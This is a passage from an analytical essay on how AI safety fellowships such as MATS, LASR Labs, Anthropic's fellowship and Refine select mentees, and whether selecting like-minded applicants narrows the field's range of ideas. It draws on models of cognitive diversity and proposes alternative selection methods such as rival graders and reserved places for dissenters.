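MATS calls the ratings remarkably stable, and the average rose by only about a third of a point with partial central review. But the share of fellows with a rating of 8 or higher grew from 25% to 40%, which is harder to dismiss. Both winter cohorts did better than both summer cohorts, so comparing the two winters may be fairer. Between them, the average rose by 0.18 and the share of high ratings by 7 percentage points.

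Changes in these ratings can't settle whether central review reduces selection for agreement, because one of the four scores is for "mission alignment". If a mentor gives a like-minded fellow two extra points for this and judges the rest of their work impartially, that fellow's average rises by half a point, which is more than the whole increase from summer 2025 to winter 2026.

Dissenters could also do better research without getting higher average ratings from their mentors. Suppose central review replaces a like-minded fellow with a dissenter who deserves half a point more for skill in the research area and half a point more for carrying out the work. If the mentor rates the dissenter one point lower on mission alignment, the two fellows get the same average.

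The four scores also mostly reflect one overall impression, so a mentor's liking for a fellow may affect all of them. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a second pattern accounts for another 21% to 23% of the variation, so mentors do make some distinctions, but it isn't clear what that pattern represents.

In all four cohorts, mentors rated fellows whom the streams had chosen. Comparing the cohorts therefore shows how satisfied mentors were with their own choices under slightly different conditions. A mentor who strongly prefers agreement could be equally satisfied in every cohort.

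Other measures of success aren't much help. Reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes. According to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, those grades correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23 in winter 2024–25, 0.11 in summer 2025 and 0.06 in winter 2026, and had almost no relationship with whether fellows published. Publications take time, and by May 2026 only 14% of the winter 2026 fellows had one, compared with 70% to 80% of fellows from the previous winter. None of these measures records whether a fellow agrees with the mentor.

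It is also unclear whether the automated reviewing of 2026 finds promising people as well as the human reviewing it replaced. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* applied a simplified version of the new method to fellows from the two earlier cohorts. This version counted how many skills a language model judged each person to know, to have used, or to be expert in. The counts explained about 5% of the variation in mentors' ratings in one cohort and 6% in the other, while human reviewers' scores explained 16% and 18%.

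MATS points out that this comparison is unfair to the new method because it left out the fuller scores that MATS used in 2026. The human reviewers had rated applicants' motivation, and the mentors had rated mission alignment, so the reviewers may also have predicted the mentors' ratings better partly because both groups were looking for the same commitment. A screen that did not measure that commitment could do worse on this test while being fairer to skeptics.

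The summer 2026 cohort would be the best test of full central review, but no mentor ratings for it seem to be public.

### Programs that admit people first

Some fellowships give mentors much less say over who gets in. The clearest case is LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London in which teams of three or four write a research paper with a supervisor. In its call for the cohort starting in January 2027, LASR Labs says it will make offers after a skills assessment and an interview. Participants then spend an introductory week critically examining several projects and the agendas behind them. They state their project preferences only at the end of that week, and LASR Labs sorts them into teams.

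LASR Labs invited applications before announcing the supervisors, so applicants couldn't have known whose papers to read or whose opinions to repeat in the hope of getting a place. Past participants include chemists and physicists who had never worked directly on AI safety. But every project has to address existential risk through a concrete account of how the harm might happen, so the critic from the earlier example might get in and then find nothing worth working on.

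Anthropic's fellowship, which has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, also matches fellows with mentors after admission. Its job advertisement for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 lists an application with a reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion, but mentions no separate application to a mentor. Anthropic says mentors then pitch projects to the fellows, who choose one and develop it with the mentor over four months.

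Central admission reduces an individual mentor's power more than it reduces Anthropic's. The research has to fit the company's priorities, and Anthropic advertises for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks and would be interested in a full-time job there. Anthropic doesn't say who leads the research discussion. If future mentors lead it, they could still favor people who see the problem as they do, although a mentor couldn't be sure of getting the person they favored.

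Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research center Constellation, has two streams that work differently. In the *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, particular mentors screen applicants through work tests or requests for writing samples before the final interview, which is close to what MATS does. Constellation also expects the strongest applicants to this stream to be deeply familiar with catastrophic risks from AI.

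In Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, applicants take a coding test, then work tests, and then have an interview. They get a mentor at the start of the program, when their host organization pitches projects to them. Constellation asks for only basic knowledge of AI safety but adds that some mentors prefer advanced knowledge, so mentors' wishes seem to have some influence on admission. Both streams encourage applicants to name a referee from Constellation's network if they can, which may be a bigger obstacle for an outsider than any mentor's opinions.

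| Program | Mentors' part in admission | When fellows settle on a project |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | They rank the applicants | Usually within a stream they applied to |
| Astra, strategy and governance | They screen applicants to work with them | Mostly within the mentor's priorities |
| Astra, empirical | Unclear | At the start, after hearing pitches |
| Anthropic | No mentor-specific stage | After admission, when mentors pitch |
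| LASR Labs | No supervisor-specific stage | After a week of examining projects |

MATS's megastream is an exception to the first row, because its fellows choose projects after they arrive.

Admitting people before matching them with mentors changes who gets in more than who works with whom. In a hypothetical program with 100 places, half the mentors favor light tools such as probes and half favor taking models apart completely. The applicants are equally able, but 40% agree with the first camp, 40% agree with the second, and 20% think both approaches are misguided. This last group gets no places if the mentors choose and insist on agreement, but about 20 if the program chooses without regard to these views. The other 80 or so can still all pick a mentor from their own camp, and their pairings will be as like-minded as before.

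The 20 dissenters will have to work with someone they disagree with, or persuade a mentor to supervise a project of their own. Some may adopt the mentor's framing, either because the mentor turns out to be right or because agreeing is easier. LASR Labs at least gives them a week to compare agendas before they choose.

Fellows may also have reasons to agree after the program admits them. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows have gone on to work there full-time. A fellow who wants a job there still has to impress people at the company, and may not want to dispute their research priorities during the four-month program.

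## Does choosing like-minded mentees narrow the range of ideas?

If every mentor picked only people who agreed with them, each stream would be uniform, but the cohort could still contain many different views because the mentors disagree with one another.

Suppose 100 applicants compete for 20 places. Forty favor approach A, 30 favor B, 20 favor C, five favor D, and five think all four approaches are mistaken. Four mentors take five mentees each. A simple measure of the variety among the mentees is

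1 − Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of mentees in group i. The result is the chance that two random draws from the cohort produce people from different groups. It is 0 if everyone agrees, and at most 0.8 with five groups.

| How the program fills its places | A | B | C | D | None of these | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mentor per approach, each choosing like-minded people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
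| In proportion to the applicants' views | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.705 |
| Three A mentors and one B mentor, each choosing like-minded people | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |

When the four mentors all differ, choosing like-minded mentees gives slightly more variety than a representative draw, because D applicants get a quarter of the places despite being only a twentieth of the pool. The D mentor has to take all five of them, however weak they are. When three of the four mentors favor A, choosing like-minded mentees cuts the variety roughly in half. If the same four mentors chose at random, the variety would be about 0.68 on average.

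The five applicants who reject all four approaches get no places in either like-minded case. The measure does not reflect this, since 0.75 is higher than 0.705. It also treats any two approaches as equally different, although A and B might be closely related and D very different from both.

The measure also doesn't capture where the disagreement is. With one mentor per approach, any two mentees who disagree are in different streams, so nobody has a colleague on the same project who doubts its premise. MATS's mixed housing and its seminars presenting opposing views may partly make up for this.

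### Who selects the mentors

If mentors insist on agreement, the mix of views among mentors determines the mix among mentees. In MATS's chain of trust, the program selects advisers, who select mentors, who select mentees. The advisory board was one of the changes MATS planned after its winter 2023–24 program.

For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and requested a total of 223 mentees, but MATS expected to have places for only 80. To assess the applicants, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 took part. These advisers came from nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, think tanks and grantmakers. They rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly those working in their own areas, and the median applicant received four ratings.

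As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone with an average rating of 7 or more. It also accepted some people rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisers had biases. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to the specialists' ratings. It also accepted one late applicant because that person was very prominent in the field.

The table shows the result by track. "AI agency" covers theoretical work on agents, cooperation between AI systems, and how AI systems could learn values. The last row shows the measure from the example.

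| Track | Prospective mentors | Accepted mentors | Share accepted | Mentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Variety | 0.79 | 0.79 | | 0.77 |

By this measure, the advisers hardly narrowed the field. They also don't seem to have simply favored their own areas. Interpretability and control were the most common areas among the 12 advisers, with six working on each, yet interpretability had the lowest acceptance rate and control was in the track with the highest. Interpretability experts may have been harsh on work they knew well, like the evaluators in the medical school experiment, or MATS may have thought it already had enough interpretability.

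Tracks are broad, though. Seven interpretability mentors might disagree widely or all be working on probes, and mentors in different tracks can share premises that outsiders would question. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues. They described close-knit networks and shared jargon and saw a potential risk of "epistemic monoculture", but they didn't measure how uniform people's views were.

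Applicants who reject every current approach would need a mentor who also rejects them, and advisers who work on those approaches would have to rate that mentor highly. A fair-minded adviser might, but advisers can misjudge unfamiliar work for the same reasons mentors can, and only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations.

Outsiders can't check the individual ratings. One reader of MATS's account objected that totals by field weren't enough to audit the chain of selection, and asked for the advisers' names. MATS replied that anonymity helps advisers be honest, but later named ten of the 12 advisers with their consent, including Nanda. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS disregarded any ratings they gave themselves.

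For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be MATS mentors. MATS planned to use almost the same selection process, with five new advisers joining the ten it had named. The advisers' opinions matter more when MATS accepts a smaller share of prospective mentors, and that share fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 44% in winter 2024–25 and 27% for winter 2026.

A program can also widen the range by adding areas. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS (2026) announced tracks for biosecurity and for founding new organizations. The epidemiologist from the earlier example could now apply to mentors who share her concerns, even if interpretability mentors kept choosing as they did before. Still, about three-quarters of applicants in the previous round had chosen the Empirical track.

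### How much applicants sort themselves

Most of the 108 people who accepted a MATS place in summer 2026 joined one of their top three streams. MATS found that 22% joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 17% joined one they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a ranking. Of the 90 who joined a stream they had ranked, 44% got their first choice.

We can't tell from these figures whether the match in views comes from the applicants' choices or the mentors'. Suppose that, in the program with three A mentors and one B mentor, the mentors don't care about agreement but applicants apply only to mentors they agree with. The 40 people who favor A apply to the A mentors, the 30 who favor B apply to the B mentor, and the other 30 don't apply. The mentors choose at random and still get 15 people who favor A and five who favor B. The variety is 0.375, the same as if the mentors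 had insisted on agreement, and in both cases every mentee could be in their first-choice stream.

The 108 are also only people who accepted an offer, so they don't include anyone whose favorite mentor rejected them for disagreeing and who then got no offer or turned one down.

Some signs suggest that applicants aren't firmly attached to one agenda. On the first form, they could name the streams that interested them, and MATS found that a meaningful fraction later applied to, and were ranked by, streams they hadn't named. This is partly an artifact, because naming streams was optional for most tracks, and 10% of the applicants to those tracks who reached the mentor stage had named none. The rest may have been open to several framings, or may just have wanted a better chance of being accepted.

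### Why a field might want variety

More variety is useful only if it leads to better research. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They have two methods, and everyone agrees that the first is more promising. Each chemist sensibly chooses it, so if only the second method works, they never find the structure.

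In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where n is the number of people using it, p is the best chance it could ever have, and k is how quickly it responds to extra people. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. A community of N people then does best by putting

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

of them on the better method, and the rest on the other.

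Suppose a program has 20 mentees, the better approach has at most a 60% chance of success, the other has at most 20%, and k is 0.2. The formula assigns 12.75 mentees to the better approach, so 13 should work on it and seven on the other. The overall chance of success is then 71%, compared with 59% if all 20 work on the better approach. Moving the seven to the better approach would raise its chance by only about 3 percentage points and lose the 15 points the other contributes.

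All 20 could agree that the first approach is better, as long as seven of them were willing to work on the second. But Kitcher notes that this requires people to put the community's success ahead of their own chance of being right. Ambition can lead a few people to the second approach. If everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning a prize, and people switch whenever it improves their own chances, two of the 20 settle on the second approach and the chance of success is 65%. A mentor who believes in the second approach and picks mentees who also believe in it can create the better division without anyone having to work on an approach they think is worse.

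In another version, a method achieves little until enough people use it. One person who switches to a neglected method gains almost nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can change direction and take the students along. A stream of five like-minded mentees may do the same on a small scale, so uniformity within the stream can help sustain an unpopular approach in the field.

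The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how long such variety should last in a 2010 paper on "transient diversity". In Zollman's model, researchers test whichever option they currently think is best, and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. A run of misleading results can persuade everyone to drop the better option, and then nobody tests it again. This happens less often if researchers hear from fewer colleagues or start with extreme opinions. But if both conditions hold, the researchers may never agree on the better option. Zollman writes that "Both together make the diversity too stable", in a passage quoted on Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* page.

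A cohort of like-minded streams could have both features if each stream has strong opinions and rarely talks to the others. Contact between streams would then be more useful than in a cohort with mixed streams.

What the streams talk about may also matter. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated researchers choosing between two old theories of burning. On the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance, so solids should get lighter. On the oxygen theory, burning solids take up gas and should get heavier. Eight researchers saw only how much gas a fire took up, and eight saw only the change in mass, which favored the oxygen theory.

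When the two groups shared what each theory predicted but not which one they favored, the gas group kept favoring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favor oxygen. By analogy, an interpretability stream and a control stream could share results all summer without changing each other's framing. But the group with the decisive evidence was right in this simulation, and a group that was confidently wrong might have been just as persuasive.

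Other models also favor variety under some conditions. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2018), a mix of research strategies protected a simulated community from the weaknesses of any single one. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that variety in how researchers learn helped only when the problems were difficult enough. Alignment is probably difficult enough, if the people working on it are right about how hard it is.

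Real examples are harder to find. Zollman's example was peptic ulcers, most of which are caused by a bacterium. Researchers neglected the bacterial explanation for about 30 years, supposedly because a famous 1954 study of 1,180 people had found no bacteria in the stomach. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the English-language literature from the decade before that study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the idea. They doubt that historians will easily find other cases where too much communication did this kind of harm. The ulcer case still shows that a field can neglect a correct idea for decades, but it is poor evidence for Zollman's explanation.

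### Mentees who combine or leave their mentors' topics

Two large studies have compared scientists' careers with how closely their work resembled their mentors'. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) covered 18,856 people, mostly neuroscientists, who had one mentor for their doctorate and another for their postdoctoral work. It measured similarity by comparing the words in abstracts. It counted trainees as having continued in academia if they went on to train at least one person, and about 60% did not.

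Trainees were more likely to continue if their two mentors did dissimilar work, but also if their own work was close to their postdoctoral mentor's. Liénard and colleagues conclude that the most successful trainees combine ideas from different mentors. The difference between the mentors' work was a fairly minor factor, contributing about a fifth as much to the model's fit as the number of people the postdoctoral mentor had trained.

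This is stronger evidence for choosing mentees who have learned something the mentor doesn't know than for choosing mentees who think the mentor is wrong. The epidemiologist would bring different training to an interpretability stream even if she adopted its framing immediately, while the critic might have the same training as the mentor. A fellowship lasts only a few months, so uniform streams may also do less harm if mentees later work with someone who has a different agenda.

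*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It compared mentors who later won a prize with mentors who had very similar records up to that point but didn't win one. Protégés of the future winners were about twice as likely to win prizes themselves. Whoever their mentor was, protégés did better if they studied different topics from the mentor and wrote few of their papers with them. The odds of winning a prize were about 78% lower (1.5 lower in log odds) for protégés who wrote all their papers with their mentor than for those who wrote none with them.

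Matching the mentors makes it more likely that good mentoring contributed to the protégés' success. It doesn't show that leaving the mentor's topic also helped them succeed, because the most original people may be the most likely to leave. The protégés also became independent over the course of a career, and many could have agreed with their mentors at the start. A mentor could select five mentees who share their assumptions and still encourage them to develop their own ideas.

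Variety among mentors may also make careers riskier. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) covers 95,502 scientists, mainly mathematicians, and finds that those whose doctoral supervisors came from more distant fields were more likely to train many students later, but also more likely to train none. That risk might be more acceptable for a field that needs a few breakthroughs than for a newcomer who needs a job.

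None of these studies measured whether the scientists were right or whether their fields progressed faster. A scientist can win prizes and train dozens of students while working within a mistaken framing.

### The case for concentration

Kitcher's formula sometimes recommends putting everyone on one approach. If k is 0.05 instead of 0.2 in the worked example, progress grows much more slowly as people are added, and 20 mentees are too few to saturate even the better approach. All 20 should work on it, for a success chance of about 38%. Moving even one person to the other approach would slightly lower the overall chance of success. A small field with slow, difficult projects may be in this position.

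Disagreement also takes time. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) says that it creates extra coordination work, difficulty communicating and tension between people with different methods in human research groups. The paper argues that communities of varied AI models could explore rival approaches without most of these problems. If so, a mentor might test an unpopular idea without recruiting anyone who believes in it, though the mentor would still have to take the results seriously.

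Urgency is another reason to concentrate. Kitcher also models a choice between two rival theories when there is a deadline. Dividing the researchers is better if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each theory is true, and p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. Having everyone on the true theory by the deadline is worth u₁, and having everyone on the false one is worth −u₁. A divided community is worth u₂, which is smaller than u₁, if it settles the question and zero if it doesn't.

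Suppose u₁ is 100, u₂ is 50 and p is 0.6. Dividing the researchers is worth 30. For a mentor who is 80% sure of the first theory, putting everyone on it is worth 60, so the mentor should want the whole field to work on it. Someone who is 55% sure values that at only 10 and should want to divide the field. The two options are worth the same to a mentor who is 65% sure.

Kitcher's assumption that the loss is only as large as the gain may be wrong for alignment, where relying on a false theory could be catastrophic. If the loss when everyone is wrong is greater than 250, even the mentor who is 80% sure should prefer to divide the field.

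A program also has less reason to be confident than its mentors. If half of them are 80% sure of one theory and half are 80% sure of the other, a program that trusts them equally should give each theory a 50% chance. In Kitcher's original model, concentrating on one theory is then worth nothing on average, while dividing is still worth 30. The program should therefore divide its places between the two camps, even though each mentor would rather give every place to their own camp.

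## How else could mentees be chosen?

A program could admit people who don't want to work within anyone else's agenda, or mentors could keep choosing but change how they do it. Adam Shimi tried the first option in 2022 with Refine, a three-month incubator at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Shimi wanted to create conceptual alignment researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Conceptual researchers work mainly on what the alignment problem is and how to approach it.

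### Refine

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) gives Shimi's reasons. Most programs relied on mentors who already had an agenda. While learning the field, newcomers picked up their mentor's "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what the problem consists of. Shimi thought this made it hard to explore a very different approach later. Newcomers who worked alone avoided this, but got almost no feedback. Shimi also thought people wrongly believed a good conceptual researcher had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning.

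Refine looked for applicants who were "relentlessly resourceful", had access to "weird and different ideas and frames", and understood the alignment problem, in that order of priority. Experience in alignment could help, but Shimi warned in a reply about the program that it might be a problem if it came with "too strong ontological commitment". MATS later did roughly the opposite with its relevance multiplier, which discounts research experience far from the chosen streams.

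Five people took part from August to October 2022. Two knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment research makes progress, then ten weeks developing ideas, discussing them with Shimi and writing them up. As a generalist mentor, Shimi was supposed to see the value and the problems in almost any approach. Five established researchers, including Hubinger and Kosoy, agreed to judge some of the results, which may have given participants a reason to stay close to ideas those five would recognize.

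Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports what the five participants were doing a few weeks after the program ended. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but neither was radically different from established approaches. One was still developing a bet, one had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this as zero out of five against the original goal. The participants had also published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all of them said they would highly recommend the program.

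Shimi mainly blamed Refine's advertising, selection and training. Refine had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so its applicants were alike in many ways and were never going to include a linguist or a sociologist. It hadn't selected strongly enough for people who could generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes, cope with working independently and start on conceptual alignment right away. Each participant needed to improve in at least one of these respects. The program should also have taught more about existing approaches early on and spent more time finding flaws in them.

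The advertising problem is a case of induced homophily. Even with the strongest preference for unusual thinkers, Shimi would still have to choose among people who had seen the advertisement.

Conjecture planned no further cohorts of Refine. Running the program properly would have taken more effort, MATS was growing and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas, and Shimi considered Conjecture's own research on how to tackle alignment more neglected. Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new agendas, because it leaves the hardest question, what needs to be done, to somebody else.

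A result of zero out of five is very weak evidence about whether this kind of selection works. If each participant had a 10% chance of starting a radically different agenda, five participants would produce none 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Even with a 45% chance each, they would produce none about one time in twenty. Ordinary apprenticeships probably produce such agendas much less than 10% of the time, so Refine could have been several times better and still have looked like a failure. Refine also had no comparison group, and a few weeks is a short time to judge a new agenda. Shimi's three explanations are all plausible, but they applied to the same five people, so the results can't show which mattered most.

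### Applying with one's own project

For winter 2026, MATS still let people apply with their own research proposals, as it had in winter 2022. The current MATS FAQ, for the January 2027 cohort, doesn't mention the option. MATS says applicants to some streams may need to write a longer research proposal, but they write it for a particular mentor.

MATS now has a separate program for independent work, the MATS Residency. MATS's *Applications for the 2027 Winter intake open on August 25th, 2026* announces up to 30 places a year for experienced researchers, each lasting 6 to 24 months. One of the residency's three tracks, Incubation, is for people starting a new agenda or organization, and MATS says it doesn't suit anyone who wants to join or extend an existing agenda. This is close to what Shimi wanted, but it is for people who have already shown they can do research. The first residents start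 in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

Residents submit their own plan, and the Residency team reviews it, sometimes with outside advice. MATS judges the work above all by how much it could reduce catastrophic risk, so the critic from the earlier example would probably have to present a project that questions one of the risks as a way to reduce the others. Incubation applicants must also describe what evidence from their first 90 days would make them revise, pause or stop the project, which they can do well under any framing.

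Reviewers have preferences too, so applicants may still tailor their proposals when mentors don't take part in the selection. MATS lists three areas it is most excited about, including the safe automation of alignment research, and says it doesn't mean to limit applicants. But an applicant with an odd idea may still propose something from the list, for the same reason that applicants propose safe projects to mentors.

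GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* is another way for newcomers to bring their own questions. Fellows choose an AI governance topic to research, exploring the field for two weeks before settling on a proposal with input from a supervisor. GovAI selects fellows through a written application, a 20-minute automated assessment, a paid work test and an interview, and looks for "even-handed" research and comfort in expressing uncertainty. But the fellowship covers governance rather than technical alignment, so it wouldn't help someone with a new idea about hidden goals.

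PIBBSS, which brings in researchers from other fields, doesn't require a project. Applicants develop a proposal and find a mentor during several rounds of interviews, according to its call for the fellowship that started in Cape Town in November 2026. The fields listed in the call include linguistics, political theory and the humanities, which Refine failed to reach. Shimi wrote in 2022 that PIBBSS had gathered a more varied group than other programs but also had trouble with the social sciences.

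In early 2026, PIBBSS and Iliad, an organization for applied mathematics in alignment, ran a six-week residency for mathematicians and physicists that was meant to end in a research proposal. They suggested 35 research directions, marking 20 as more developed and leaving 15 for residents to develop. Residents worked with established mentors but could start a new direction. Iliad has since turned the pilot into a regular fellowship and a taught course. It said it would select participants for its autumn 2026 programs on "estimated mathematical strength". That criterion doesn't mention framing, but like Kosoy's problems, it may favor people who think alignment needs a mathematical theory.

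### Reverse MATS

In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel, Ammann and a third participant, Matt, discussed a more unusual arrangement they called "Reverse MATS", in which junior alignment people would help senior researchers from other fields, instead of the other way around. Gietelink Oldenziel had been one of Refine's five participants.

A newcomer who has read a lot about alignment but has no mentor could become a research assistant to an expert in a field such as information theory or complexity science. The two would look for a connection between that field and alignment, which might lead to a new agenda. The newcomer would mainly help the expert avoid obvious mistakes. For example, alignment researchers often point out that a trained system may not pursue the goal its developers rewarded, but a busy expert from another field could miss this and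 build a research program on the assumption that it will.

This would reverse who brings the framing. The senior person, who decides most of what the pair works on, would have no alignment agenda to protect. But the assistant could still pass on the usual assumptions, and the most talkative believers might be the most eager to take the job.

The participants saw several obstacles. Senior academics don't browse fellowship advertisements, so somebody would have to approach them individually. No introduction to the subject looked respectable enough for an academic to base a project on. One participant doubted that junior helpers should be central to the plan and preferred workshops and a network of peers. Another wanted academics who care about alignment, believe it needs theoretical progress and accept the importance of large language models. These requirements may be sensible, but they would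 bring back much of the selection for agreement that the arrangement could otherwise avoid.

No current program seems to pair people in this way. The closest is the Bridge track of the MATS Residency, which is for experienced researchers from fields such as physics, neuroscience and law. Those new to AI safety get an orientation week, then spend three weeks reframing a piece of their earlier work around a threat that safety researchers already study. They don't get a junior partner, and they have little time to question the threat before they have to fit their work to it.

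### Asking for the best objection

The easiest change for an ordinary mentor is to ask every applicant for the strongest objection to the mentor's own work. Hubinger offered a similar question as one of three choices. If the question were compulsory, applicants could not avoid disagreement, and they would know before applying that the mentor can tolerate it. Doubters who had expected a lower mark for disagreeing would then see a better chance of getting in, and so more reason to make the effort of applying.

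Asking applicants for an objection to the mentor's work could give the mentor better evidence of ability than agreement does, because a good objection is hard to produce without understanding the work. Nobody has published a test of whether such questions attract dissenters or help mentors find better researchers.

The question adds little work if it replaces another essay. The main difficulty is that the mentor marks the answers and may prefer minor objections. Applicants can exploit this by choosing a weakness the mentor has already admitted. An applicant to Nanda's stream who wrote about the failures of sparse autoencoders would be agreeing with Nanda. It would help to ask for an objection the mentor hasn't answered, along with a result that would show who is right. An applicant who agrees with the mentor could still write an excellent answer, but the question only needs to give dissenters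 a fair chance.

### Stating a view one rejects

Applicants could also write a short defense of a view they reject, and people who hold that view would try to tell it apart from defenses written by fellow believers. This is called an ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. It measures whether applicants understand a view without requiring them to believe it. A critic who understands the mentor's framing should pass easily when defending it, and a believer should fail when defending a rival agenda they have only heard caricatured.

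In *The ideological turing test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) had people on opposite sides of three British debates imitate their opponents. According to Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, the debates were about Brexit, COVID-19 vaccination and veganism, and 54% to 71% of the imitations passed by one criterion. People who passed were less inclined to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. That suggests the test measures something a mentor might want, though it doesn't show that people who pass do better research.

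The ideological Turing test may be too easy to help much with selection. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Americans wrote 100 words explaining why they belonged to a party, and some of them were pretending to belong to the other one. Then 746 readers each judged 16 statements, with a bonus of up to $4 for guessing correctly which were real. Both sides imitated each other convincingly. If alignment applicants passed as often as participants in the British study, the test would remove less than half of them, but a mentor who takes one applicant in twenty has to reject 95%.

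Alignment framings are less familiar than party politics, so more applicants might fail. But many, like the epidemiologist, would fail because they hadn't read enough. A one-page summary of each view would make the test fairer to applicants like her.

Applicants could cheat by lying about which views they reject. Someone who agrees with the mentor could claim to disagree, then write a sincere defense of the mentor's view. To prevent this, the mentor could assign everyone the same two opposing views and have supporters of each view judge the statements. With 20 finalists, two statements each and three judges per statement, there would be 120 readings, which would take about four hours in total at two minutes each. A language model could write both statements in seconds, so applicants would need to write them under supervision.

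### Adding a grader from a rival agenda

Someone from a rival agenda can recognize good work that the mentor finds hard to judge. In the earlier example with 5% acceptance, the mentor's scores had a reliability of 0.7 for applicants with the familiar framing and 0.3 for the others, and applicants with the familiar framing got 83% of the places.

Suppose a rival grader has the opposite reliabilities for the two groups and makes independent errors. If true ability has a variance of 1, a score with reliability λ has a noise variance of 1/λ − 1, so each applicant gets one score with a noise variance of 0.43 and another with 2.33. Averaging the two scores gives a noise variance of (0.43 + 2.33) / 4, or 0.69. Every applicant's average then has a reliability of 1 / 1.69, or 0.59, and each group gets half the places.

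| Who grades | Places filled by the mentor's framing group | Average ability of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor alone | 83% | 1.51 |
| The mentor and a like-minded colleague | 74% | 1.68 |
| The mentor and a rival, with equal weight | 50% | 1.59 |
| The mentor and a rival, each with more weight on familiar work | 50% | 1.77 |

In this example, a rival grader always improves balance more than a like-minded colleague does, but finds abler people only if each grader's score gets more weight on work that grader understands. Graders could report their confidence in each score to help set those weights. A rival also helps only applicants whose framing they know, so an applicant whose framing is new to both graders would still be hard to judge.

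A program could go further and let the rival override the mentor. Some research funders have a similar override, called a golden ticket, that lets one reviewer rescue a proposal the others would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programs a golden ticket since 2017.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested the idea behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang ranked the rejected papers in different ways, selected the top ones under each ranking, and compared how often other researchers later cited them. When Wang selected a tenth as many papers as the conference had accepted, those with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The papers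 with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers drawn at random.

This favors averaging the graders' scores over giving one of them an override. But the reviewers never used actual golden tickets, and might have saved them for cases where they knew something the scores didn't show. Wang couldn't find citation records for about 30% of the papers. The study also measured average citations, whereas supporters of golden tickets hope for a few exceptional successes. And a conference reviewer who is alone in liking a paper doesn't necessarily belong to a different school of thought from the other reviewers.

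The rival has to spend time on another stream's applicants, so a mentor might ask for help only with the finalists. Applicants who know that two opponents will read their work may write something bland that neither dislikes. Wang cites research showing that one reviewer's negative information carries disproportionate weight in group evaluations, which would give bland work an advantage. The graders should therefore score separately, and neither should have a veto over the first selection.

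### Reserving a place for a dissenter

Reserving a place for a mentee who disagrees with the mentor works whatever the mentor's reason for preferring agreement. It also gives the mentor someone with a motive to look for evidence against the mentor's research agenda, as in Che and Kartik's model. No alignment fellowship appears to have tried it.

Reserving one place for a dissenter may reduce the group's ability only slightly, if at all. Suppose 100 people apply for five places, 20 of them are dissenters, ability is unrelated to opinion, and the mentor judges ability perfectly but would otherwise never choose a dissenter. The reserved place goes to the ablest dissenter, whose average rank among the 100 is 4.8. That person replaces the fifth-ablest of the other applicants, whose average rank is 6.2, so the group is slightly abler on average.

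If the mentor was already impartial, the top five include a dissenter 68% of the time, and reserving a place for one makes no difference. In the other 32% of cases, it replaces the fifth-best applicant with, on average, about the tenth-best. The mentor might also have to supervise the dissenter more closely, especially if they disagree about which experiments to run.

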